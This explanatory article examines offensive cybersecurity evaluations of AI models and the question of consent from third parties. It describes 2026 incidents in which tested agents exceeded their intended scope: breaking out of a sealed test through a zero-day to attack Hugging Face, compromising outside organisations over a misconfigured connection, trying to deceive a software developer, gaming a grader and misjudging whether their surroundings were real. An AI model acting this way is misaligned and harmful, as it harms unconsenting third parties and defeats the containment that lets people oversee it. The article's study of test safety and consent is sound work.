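# Offensive cybersecurity tests of AI models and the people they attacked without consent

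## What an offensive cyber evaluation is and who runs one

An offensive cyber evaluation is a test in which an AI model attacks computer systems so that testers can measure what it could do. The testers invent the targets, such as a fictional company whose servers exist only for the test. In 2026, during several tests run by AI companies, a contractor and a UK government institute, models attacked real targets. They broke into companies' systems and tried to trick a software developer into approving malicious code. The affected third parties, meaning the people and organisations that the models attacked or deceived, had not agreed to take part.

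### Agents, flags and ranges

An offensive cyber evaluation tests an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that works toward a goal without a person directing each step. A language model alone only produces text, so a surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, runs each command the model writes on a computer and returns the output. The model then writes the next command, and this cycle can continue for hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined seven test runs in which Claude had attacked real systems and found that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The commands normally run inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what code can do and reach. Containment is the general term for the technical limits that keep a tested model from touching anything outside the test.

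Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which human security specialists also train on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and learns that secret information (the flag) is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag, but is not told how.

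Suppose a prompt tells the agent that it is a security expert, that a furniture wholesaler's network occupies a certain block of addresses, and that a file on the accounts server holds a string of 32 characters. The agent scans the block and finds three machines. One runs an out-of-date web application, so the agent uses a published attack to gain a command line on that machine. It finds a database password in a settings file there. The test's designer has given the accounts server the same password, so the agent logs in, opens the file and submits the string. A scoring program then marks the run a success.

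The block of addresses in that prompt is part of the test's scope, which lists the systems and people the agent may attack and the methods it may use. A scoring program may ignore scope and check only the string. OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a software flaw to get the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader did not check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so getting the flag by cheating earned the same score as getting it by exploiting that flaw.

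A cyber range is a larger exercise, a simulated network of several machines with weaknesses that let an attacker move from one to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds ranges because a single capture-the-flag task tests one skill, while a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many machines. A range can also end in a flag, as a capture-the-flag task does. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent lost nothing by being noisy or trying everything.

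AISI's hardest range to date, Zero Energy, is better defended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network modelled on that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research systems and automated protection on the machines, but still no security staff watching. The agent starts on an attacking machine with a network connection and no login, and must recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. AISI planted no route to it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168.

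### Why testers switch off the filters

Developers release their strongest models with cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block harmful hacking requests, such as requests for malware. If an agent fails a capability test with the filters on, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filters stopped it. Filters also fail, and in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) the UK government warned that determined people could break a model's safeguards or exploit poor security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company deciding how strong its filters must be therefore wants to know what the model can do without them, and so does a government trying to judge what a skilled attacker might gain. OpenAI (2026) describes the aim as an estimate of "maximal cyber capabilities".

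No test fully measures that maximum. A run shows what a model managed with a particular harness, budget and amount of time, and more of any of these may raise the score. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An evaluation result is therefore better read as a lower bound on the model's ability, and testers always have a reason to loosen the conditions further.

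Some tests loosen these restrictions by giving the model live internet access. The security firm Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some threat scenarios lose their realism without it, because real attackers use the internet. AISI has given a similar reason, adding that its agents needed to download tools. The argument has some force, but it doesn't apply to every test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran all its Zero Energy evaluations with the internet off, and the models still showed abilities that no earlier range had brought out. An offline range cannot measure skills that require the internet, such as researching a target's staff or using public services as a staging post.

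Turning off the classifiers makes a test riskier. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first disclosed. Without classifiers, a test depends on its containment and on whatever restraint the model has.

That restraint comes from safety training, which is separate from the classifiers. Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests and avoid harmful acts, and the effects remain when the filters are removed. A "helpful-only" model has not had this training and will generally do what it is told. Anthropic sometimes tests helpful-only models, but the models in its 2026 incidents were ordinary ones running without the classifiers and the usual monitoring. AISI's incident also involved models with safety training. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its staff had not told the agents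 to avoid social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access or approving something harmful) because the instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for trained models. OpenAI wrote that the models in its own July incident ran without production classifiers and with "reduced cyber refusals". Refusals come from the model itself, so the phrase may mean that OpenAI changed the model as well as removing a filter.

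### Who runs the tests, and who supplies what

AI companies control access to their unreleased models, and they run many evaluations themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for problems among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access. The companies also give outside testers access to models, often with the filters turned off.

Governments also run these evaluations. The UK set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper gave two reasons for the state to do this work: outside tests should be free of commercial pressure, and only governments have the sensitive knowledge that national security testing requires. The paper also said that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. In roughly its first two years, AISI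 studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. It runs its tests on its own research systems and, as what it calls a trusted testing partner, can disable the developers' classifiers.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where the public would presumably learn little if something went wrong. The two institutes sometimes work together, and in July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment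 with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Evaluation contractors are private firms that build or run tests for pay. The most relevant one here is Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States. Its customers include several of the leading AI companies, and it has also done research with AISI. Irregular says a typical job involves running thousands of simulations or more, across at least two models, in about 48 to 72 hours. One of its scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular has stayed in the business since the incidents, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports later tests of an OpenAI model, from single well-defined tasks to complete attacks.

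In a contracted test, the AI company supplies the model with its filters off, and the contractor supplies the scenario and the simulated network. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt, which Anthropic describes as its own, told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed the mismatch while the tests were running. Several organizations can also contribute to a government range. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

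Independent reviewers investigate after the tests have been run. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research organisation that also evaluates models, but in the events of 2026 it investigated what other people's tests had done. That work relies more on records than on a range. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the reviewers, for an initial eight weeks. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report in August. AISI said it also intended to bring in METR. In each case the reviewer sees what the organisation under review agrees to show, which is useful but gives the reviewer less power than an inspector with a right of entry.

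### Three ways to reach the outside world

In the incidents of 2026, AI models got onto the internet in three different ways, and each points to a different failure by the testers. News coverage has tended to treat the incidents as one story about AI escaping. The three ways are easy to mix up because OpenAI's models were involved in all of them and Anthropic's in two.

Only one of these cases was a breakout, in which the models got past containment that was in place. OpenAI meant to seal its July test and left the models one route out, through Artifactory, an internally hosted program from which they could install software packages. The models found a flaw in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about (a zero-day), used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

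Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular insisted this was no "sandbox escape". The models had no barrier to defeat because the connection was open by mistake. Such mistakes are common in complicated test networks. Even in Zero Energy, a router error let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, but the error hurt nobody because the internet was off.

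An open connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's server, but not why the model attacked it. Anthropic at first did not separate these two questions, and in July it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. It has since withdrawn that judgment, after finding that Claude had reasoned in a biased way about whether its surroundings were real. It has also raised its count of incidents from three to four.

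AISI's case is different again, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between this incident and the misconfiguration at Irregular. AISI's agents used their permitted connection for purposes nobody had intended, but they did not break out of their sandbox. AISI calls these acts "unsanctioned", its term for anything an agent does beyond the limits the testers had in mind. Some of those limits were never written down for the agents. According to OpenAI (2026), the task prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not spell out how they could and could not use the open internet.

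## Consent in security testing and in research on people, before AI agents

Security testers and scientists who study people had rules for attacking or deceiving people for a useful purpose long before anyone tested AI agents. The two sets of rules developed separately. Security firms need written permission from the owners of the systems they break into. Scientists need consent from the people they study, unless an ethics board waives this requirement.

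### Permission to attack a system

Penetration testing means attacking an organisation's systems at its own request, to find the weaknesses before a criminal does. Unlike the targets in a cyber range, these systems are often in daily use, so a test can knock out a server that people need. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that experienced testers can reduce that risk but never eliminate it. NIST published the guide (SP 800-115) for US federal agencies, and other organisations can choose to follow it. Its list of tools is out of date, but its account of permission is still a useful standard.

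Permission comes before any testing. During planning, the first of four phases, the testers and the client agree on rules, set goals and record management's approval. Discovery, attack and reporting follow. The agreement goes into an assessment plan, a document called the rules of engagement, or both. The rules of engagement also authorise acts that the organisation's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into one of its machines, and this authorisation distinguishes a tester from an intruder.

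The client sets the scope, usually as a list of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. A separate "exclude list" names the systems the testers must leave alone. A company might put its payroll database there because it can't risk an outage. The test plan should describe methods just as precisely. If it allows password cracking, it should specify how the testers will get the scrambled passwords, whether by copying a file or by listening to network traffic. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to list forbidden acts too, such as creating or changing files, and to leave no room for interpretation.

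Questions about scope can still come up during a test, and the testers and the client's contact should then meet to settle them. This works only if the tester notices the question and stops to ask.

The rules of engagement also cover when to halt the test, how to restart it, and what the testers should do if they damage the network or find a real intruder already inside it. The client's administrators can receive the addresses of the testers' machines so that they can tell the test from a real attack. The leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client sign the document to confirm that they understand the test's scope and boundaries. It protects the testers as well as the client, because it proves that the client's management agreed to the testers' actions.

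In a covert test, upper management has full knowledge of the exercise and has approved it, but the IT staff are unaware of it. Testers who try to get into a building carry a signed form with contact details to show to guards or the police. Similar paperwork did not prevent the arrest of two testers from the firm Coalfire at an Iowa courthouse in 2019.

### What an owner cannot sign for

Suppose the furniture wholesaler in the earlier capture-the-flag example were a real company that had hired a penetration tester. Its director can authorise tests of the servers in its own office. But the wholesaler's web shop runs on machines rented from a cloud company and shared with other customers. An outside accounting firm has a login to the wholesaler's network, and the warehouse manager reads private email on a work laptop. A criminal would be willing to use any of these routes, but the director can't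 authorise the tester to do the same, because the director can't grant rights that belong to someone else.

The cloud company owns the machines under the web shop, and an attack that overloads one of them could also take down other customers' shops. When some of a client's systems sit on another organisation's network, Scarfone and colleagues advise that the network's owner must usually consent in writing as well. They treat machines shared by several organisations similarly. Even test traffic that only passes through a provider's network can look malicious to the provider's security staff and may break its policies.

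The accounting firm is in a similar position. An ordinary service contract lets the wholesaler use the firm's services, but not send someone to break into its systems. The firm also keeps the books of other clients, who don't know about the test. If the tester finds the firm's login on one of the wholesaler's servers, the wholesaler can let the tester use it inside the wholesaler's own network. The tester would need the firm's permission to follow the connection back into the firm's systems.

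The warehouse manager's case is more delicate, because the employer has some authority over a work laptop. Most organisations display a warning or have staff sign an agreement under which anyone who uses their systems consents to monitoring. That consent doesn't extend to a private mailbox, which the manager holds under a separate arrangement with an email company. Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers who record network traffic may capture employees' personal data, or data that doesn't belong to the organisation, and they want the legal department to address these privacy problems before the test begins. If the manager's private password appears in that traffic, the tester has no permission to try it.

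Clients can also be wrong about what they own. One mistyped digit in a block of addresses may put a stranger's server on the target list, and the stranger has not agreed to the test, whatever the client signed. Testers should therefore verify that every public address on the list belongs to the client before they start. They can look up who holds an address in public registration records.

Penetration testers may also target employees, for example by posing as a help-desk agent and asking for a password. The employer's permission then takes the place of the employee's. Scarfone and colleagues recognize that an employee who falls for the trick may be embarrassed, and they recommend using the results to improve security and not to single people out. They do not suggest asking employees for consent first, which is where a researcher would start.

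### When a researcher may go without consent

American research ethics is based largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide for biomedical and behavioural research. Federal departments apply its principles through the Common Rule, a regulation that requires an ethics board, called an institutional review board, to review the research on people that those departments fund.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to research ethics for computer scientists, sets out the three components of informed consent. Researchers must tell people what the study involves and what its risks are, people must understand this, and they must agree voluntarily. Participants can leave at any time without penalty. Their consent covers only the study they were told about, and one member of a group cannot consent for the others. In a penetration test, by contrast, one manager signs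 for everyone in the company.

Some studies would be pointless if the subjects knew about them in advance, and others involve too many people to ask. A researcher who wanted to model traffic on a main internet link, for instance, would need the consent of millions of users. In such cases a board may waive consent. The older version of the Common Rule set four conditions, which Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces, and a revision published in 2017 added another, about identifiable information. Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College uses the newer version. The board must now find, and record, that:

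1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers could not practicably do it with the identities removed;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

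"Minimal risk" here means that the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Researchers must also meet every other condition, and showing that asking for consent would ruin the experiment satisfies only the second.

These rules apply only to research on "human subjects". The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains identifiable private information. Many computer scientists assumed they had no human subjects because they studied machines, and this assumption led to trouble in Minnesota.

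### The four Menlo principles

Dittrich and colleagues wanted researchers to ask the broader question of whether their work could harm people at all. An experiment on malicious software can disrupt computers that people depend on, even if the researcher never speaks to another person. The group met over sixteen months with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It kept the three Belmont principles, adapted them to computing and added a fourth.

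Respect for persons is the principle behind informed consent. In the Menlo version, it also requires respect for people the research affects but does not target. Beneficence means avoiding harm and systematically weighing probable harms against probable benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens, and it rules out picking a group because it is convenient. The new principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to find out which laws apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

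The report accepts that research may carry some risk. In one of its examples, a researcher runs live malware on a private machine to watch how criminals control it. The malware might infect someone else's computer despite several layers of protection. A review board should compare that possibility with the infections and crashes that users already face, and weigh it against the value of understanding the malware. The researcher must tell the board about plausible risks without waiting for it to find them. Dittrich and colleagues wanted this rule because they thought boards often lacked technical expertise and could wrongly exempt a risky computing project from review.

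Researchers should also plan for accidents. They should prepare a list of people to notify. If they can't reach everyone affected, they may be able to reach a service provider that can limit the damage.

According to the report, if asking each user is impracticable, the provider that owns a network may also be able to consent on its customers' behalf. This brings research ethics close to penetration testing. The authors are cautious about relying on providers, who differ in how well they understand a study and how willing they are to act. They also warn that a waiver from an ethics board may leave a researcher legally exposed. The board can excuse the researcher from asking subjects for consent, but trespass and privacy laws can still require it from a system's owner or from the people whose messages the researcher reads.

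The Menlo Report gives detailed advice but recommends no way to enforce it. It relies on researchers to regulate themselves when their work falls outside the authority of ethics boards.

### Phishing students at Indiana University

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent students fraudulent emails to find out whether people are easier to fool when a message seems to come from a friend. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2007) published the results in *Social Phishing*. Phishing is a kind of social engineering in which the attacker pretends to be someone the victim trusts to get a password or other private information.

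The team first used simple programs to collect lists of friends from the pages of social network sites. It checked the names against the university's address book to make sure every target was an Indiana student. Each target, aged 18 to 24, received an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a page outside the university's domain that asked for their university username and password. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address.

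The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student followed the link and entered a valid password, so their figures are stricter than the click rates that companies often quote for phishing tests. In Jagatic and colleagues' 2005 draft, 349 of the 487 students (72%) who got a message that appeared to come from a friend gave up their password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) in the control group. The control group was small, but the 95% confidence intervals (68–76% and 9–23%) are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

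The site checked each password against the university's login service and did not store it. It then showed a false message that the server was overloaded, with a request to try again later. The team wanted to see how many students would keep coming back, and some returned more than 80 times.

Jagatic and colleagues submitted two plans to the university's ethics board, one for collecting the data and one for the phishing itself. The board exempted the first from its oversight and put the second through full committee review. It waived consent under the four conditions then in force, because a warning would have changed the result. After the experiment, the researchers emailed the participants to explain what had happened and invited them to comment on a blog.

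The researchers had also coordinated the attack with the university's IT policy and security offices, so they had the cooperation of the login system's owner as well as an ethics board's decision on the students' behalf. Their article mentions no such arrangement with the social network sites where they got the names.

The study involved 1,731 people. The team sent phishing messages to 921 of them and used the names and addresses of the other 810 as false senders. The campus support centre received 30 complaints (1.7% of participants), and the researchers removed seven people from the study at their request. Within three days the blog had 440 posts. Most were supportive, but the critics were furious, and some called the experiment illegal or fraudulent and wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted.

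A low number of complaints is weak evidence that people would have agreed. Hundreds of students fell for the trick but nobody admitted it on the blog, and people too embarrassed to admit it may also be unwilling to complain. The students falsely named as senders had a separate grievance, because some heard from confused friends and thought their own computers had a virus. The researchers acknowledge that these students may have changed their passwords for nothing, near the end of the semester when they were already under stress.

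The board could reasonably judge the risk minimal because the plan fixed the wording of the message, the targets and the treatment of the passwords in advance. But in a third version, which imitated a message forwarded among a group of friends, a programming error sent the email to the person who had supposedly written it. The message still fooled 139 of 260 people. Finn, who reviewed phishing experiments at Indiana, and Jakobsson, who ran them, later wrote in *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments* that such studies put ethics boards in a new situation.

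### Flawed patches from the University of Minnesota

The Linux kernel is the core of a widely used operating system. People around the world propose changes, called patches, and developers called maintainers decide which to accept. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get maintainers to accept a security flaw. They sent patches that seemed to fix small bugs but would have introduced new ones, and called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code). The patches were sent under false identities, according to an official review that Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel's mailing list. In July 2026, AISI's agents tried something similar, though nobody had planned it.

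The sources count the patches differently. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* counts five, sent from two false accounts. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) attributes four to the study, one of which turned out to be a valid fix, leaving three with real flaws. The maintainers rejected all three, though not always because they had spotted the flaw. The experiment therefore put no vulnerability into Linux, but it used up the time of people who thought they were helping a genuine contributor.

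Wu and Lu had not applied to the university's ethics board beforehand because they believed they were studying a process, not people. The board later agreed that the work was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption. The Indiana board had treated the students as human subjects and then considered whether the study met the conditions for a waiver. The Minnesota board had no need to consider those conditions because it had decided that there were no human subjects.

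In May 2021, readers were still arguing about that decision in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. One reader, who had been among the first researchers to raise the matter with the conference that accepted the paper, considered the work plainly research on people. He counted wasted time as harm and thought the intentional deception made matters worse. Another thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with a medical experiment, and worried that the comparison trivialised the abuses that research ethics exists to prevent. A third, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o, suspected that the university was protecting the US government grant that had funded the work, which could have been at risk if the university admitted that the work involved human subjects.

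The second reader had a point about severity, but under the Common Rule, people count as human subjects if researchers obtain data about them by interacting with them, even if no one is injured. The maintainers read the patches and replied to them, and their replies were the experiment's results. The board's best defence is that the data concerned the review process, not any particular maintainer. But that process consisted of individual people making decisions, so the exemption looks mistaken.

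The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in computer security, had accepted the paper. *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) reports that its four reviewers rated it in the top 5% of submissions. In April 2021, the same research group submitted new patches from an unrelated project. The university later said these were sent in good faith but were of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, thought they were a continuation of the earlier research. On 21 April, the heads of the university's computer science department, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021), announced in their *Statement on Linux Kernel research* that the kernel project had banned the whole university from contributing. They also suspended the research and promised to investigate how it had been approved.

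Kroah-Hartman called for removing and re-examining everything the group had ever submitted. A day later, Cook (2021) reported on the mailing list that the vast majority of the patches seemed to the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board to have been submitted in good faith. The board thanked 85 developers for helping with the re-review, which must have taken far more work than the original handful of patches. The ban and the suspicion also affected people at the university who were not involved in the experiment.

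The Linux Foundation demanded that the University of Minnesota disclose the flawed patches and withdraw the paper. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, it also wanted future ethics reviews to ensure that people being experimented on had consented. The researchers withdrew the paper and apologised. In the university's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". The conference responded by announcing an ethical review board for 2022.

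Their explanation was true, and the Indiana team had given its board the same reason. But it satisfies only one of the waiver conditions, and the Minnesota researchers had judged for themselves whether they met the others. They could also have used an approach from penetration testing, where management knows about a covert test but the staff don't. A few senior kernel developers could have approved the experiment in confidence and kept the power to stop it. This would have been better than telling no one, though weaker than a company's permission, because the leaders of an open project don't employ its maintainers and can't consent for them.

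### Owners and persons

Several readers arguing on LWN brought up the phishing tests that employers send to their own staff. One wrote that his workplace did this regularly without asking each employee, which he found annoying but hardly unethical. Another replied that someone senior has approved such a test, and that staff have usually accepted terms of use that let the employer monitor its systems. An employer's test can satisfy the rules of penetration testing without meeting a researcher's standard of informed consent.

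Security testing and research on people both require someone other than the person who wants to do the work to approve it beforehand, and both keep a record of that decision. They limit the methods as well as the targets. They expect people to plan for accidents and to stop if the harm exceeds what was agreed.

The rules of penetration testing protect systems by requiring the owner's permission, while research ethics protects people. A tester who breaks into a stranger's server violates the testing rules even if the server holds only old test files and no one is harmed. The Common Rule would hardly apply to that break-in if the tester obtained no data about anyone. But if the tester then deceives the server's administrator as part of a study, the administrator has a claim to consent that the owner's permission doesn't satisfy.

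The two fields also treat missing consent differently. An ethics board can let a study proceed without the subjects' consent if the risk is low enough and the other conditions are met. Penetration testing has no equivalent board. Scarfone and colleagues offer no procedure for attacking a system without its owner's agreement, even if the risk is small or the knowledge valuable.

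## How AI hacking tests were designed from 2023 to mid-2026

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At first the models were poor hackers, and a test could hardly hurt an outsider. As the models improved, one kind of test after another became too easy, and testers moved on to designs closer to a real attack, with longer tasks, larger networks, live internet access and, in a few studies, real machines or real people. Most of these changes gave a model more ways to affect someone outside the test.

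### Questions and flags

The simplest design is a question set. In September 2024, AISI described this as a common way to assess a model quickly, with testers asking the model hundreds of questions and a program scoring the answers. For example, the model might have to identify which of a few lines of code contains a security flaw. Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat. They measure what a model knows, but not whether it can use that knowledge when a server behaves unexpectedly or an attack fails on the first attempt. The tests themselves are harmless to outsiders because the model only writes text. The main danger is that a useful answer might reach a criminal.

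In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to act. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years of human experience. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

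AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. It estimates that, under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that figure to 4.7 months.

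Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI expects to take an expert at least eight hours. A test that a model always passes can't measure further improvement, so AISI had a practical reason to want harder ones.

Capture-the-flag tasks also leave out much of what real attackers do. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that most real breaches happen on live systems, where attackers reuse stolen passwords, combine several configuration mistakes and trick employees. A typical task has one weak machine and no employees. Outsiders are safe as long as the task's network is sealed, but in Irregular's tests it was not.

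### A range evaluation, from network to score

Cyber ranges fill part of this gap, though people use the term loosely. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), an academic collection of tests, includes ten "cyber ranges". In one, the agent guesses the password to a WordPress website and then gains administrator rights. AISI's ranges are much larger. It has written most about The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network.

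The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections, and someone inside one subnet can't freely move to another. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and use each machine it controls to reach others. It also has to reverse-engineer software, or work out what a program does without its original code.

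In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network. A real attacker would first have to get that access, perhaps by phishing an employee or buying a stolen password. Success on the test therefore shows what an attacker could do after getting in, but provides little evidence about whether a model could get in by itself.

AISI then gives the agent its instructions. OpenAI has described the prompt AISI used in a later range evaluation, which went wrong in July 2026. AISI told the agents to act as security experts, break into three linked simulations and retrieve the flag at the end. AISI intended the agents' authorisation to end at the range's network boundary. A penetration tester's rules of engagement would have covered methods as well as targets, but the prompt contained no rules for using the internet.

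The agent uses fairly ordinary tools on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hundreds of security programs. AISI adds some specialised tools. The harness is simple, and AISI acknowledges that a stronger one would probably raise the scores.

Each attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens. No model can process that much text at once, so the harness periodically replaces older parts of the history with a shorter version. The token limit can affect how many tasks a model solves. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that the institute and Irregular had run on their own private tasks, with far higher token limits than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

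AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds three points, going from 10 to 20 million tokens gains three points, the next three take another 20 million tokens, and the three after that take another 40 million. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI later warned that a single score does not show how much computing the agent was allowed.

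The low cost of a run also makes testing less safe, because an evaluator who can afford hundreds of long attempts will probably make them, and nobody can read them all as they happen.

AISI scores an attempt by how far the agent gets through the 32 steps, which it groups into nine milestones. This distinguishes a model that gets halfway from one that makes no progress, even if neither retrieves the data. AISI usually reports the average over ten attempts and the number that reached the end. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, in three of ten.

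No one defends the network, and AISI deliberately built a route through it. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, and said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned new ranges with active monitoring and a live response to intrusions.

If the range is sealed, even a fully successful attack harms nobody, because the fictional company has no customers or staff. For the same reason, evaluators can't use the range to test how well a model deceives people.

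### Joint tests with the American institute

AISI and CAISI have worked together since April 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Their agreement covered joint tests, shared research and access to models. Late that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. US AISI (2024) tested o1's hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. Its report covers how the agent worked, how many attempts it made and at what cost, and how staff reviewed the transcripts.

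CAISI has since published its own evaluations, several of them of Chinese models. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and gives the fullest picture of the shared method. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a known flaw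 and must turn it into a working attack. The hardest stage is to make the browser run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI combines results from many tests into one score with a method based on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

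The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

The institutes' account of how they measured ability is fairly open. They give the token limit, the number of attempts, the margins of error and the ways in which the range was easier than a real network. They don't mention whether the agents could reach the internet or who was watching them. A reader could judge whether the scores were sound but not how much risk the tests posed to outsiders, and before July 2026 few readers would have thought to ask about that risk.

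### The case for a live internet connection

AISI's main argument for connecting its ranges to the internet was that human attackers are connected too. An attacker who finds an unfamiliar database can look up its manual, search for known flaws and download a program that exploits one of them. If testers disconnect the agent, they have to guess beforehand what it will need, and it may fail only because they left out the right tool. AISI also said that open access with the filters off was common practice in the field.

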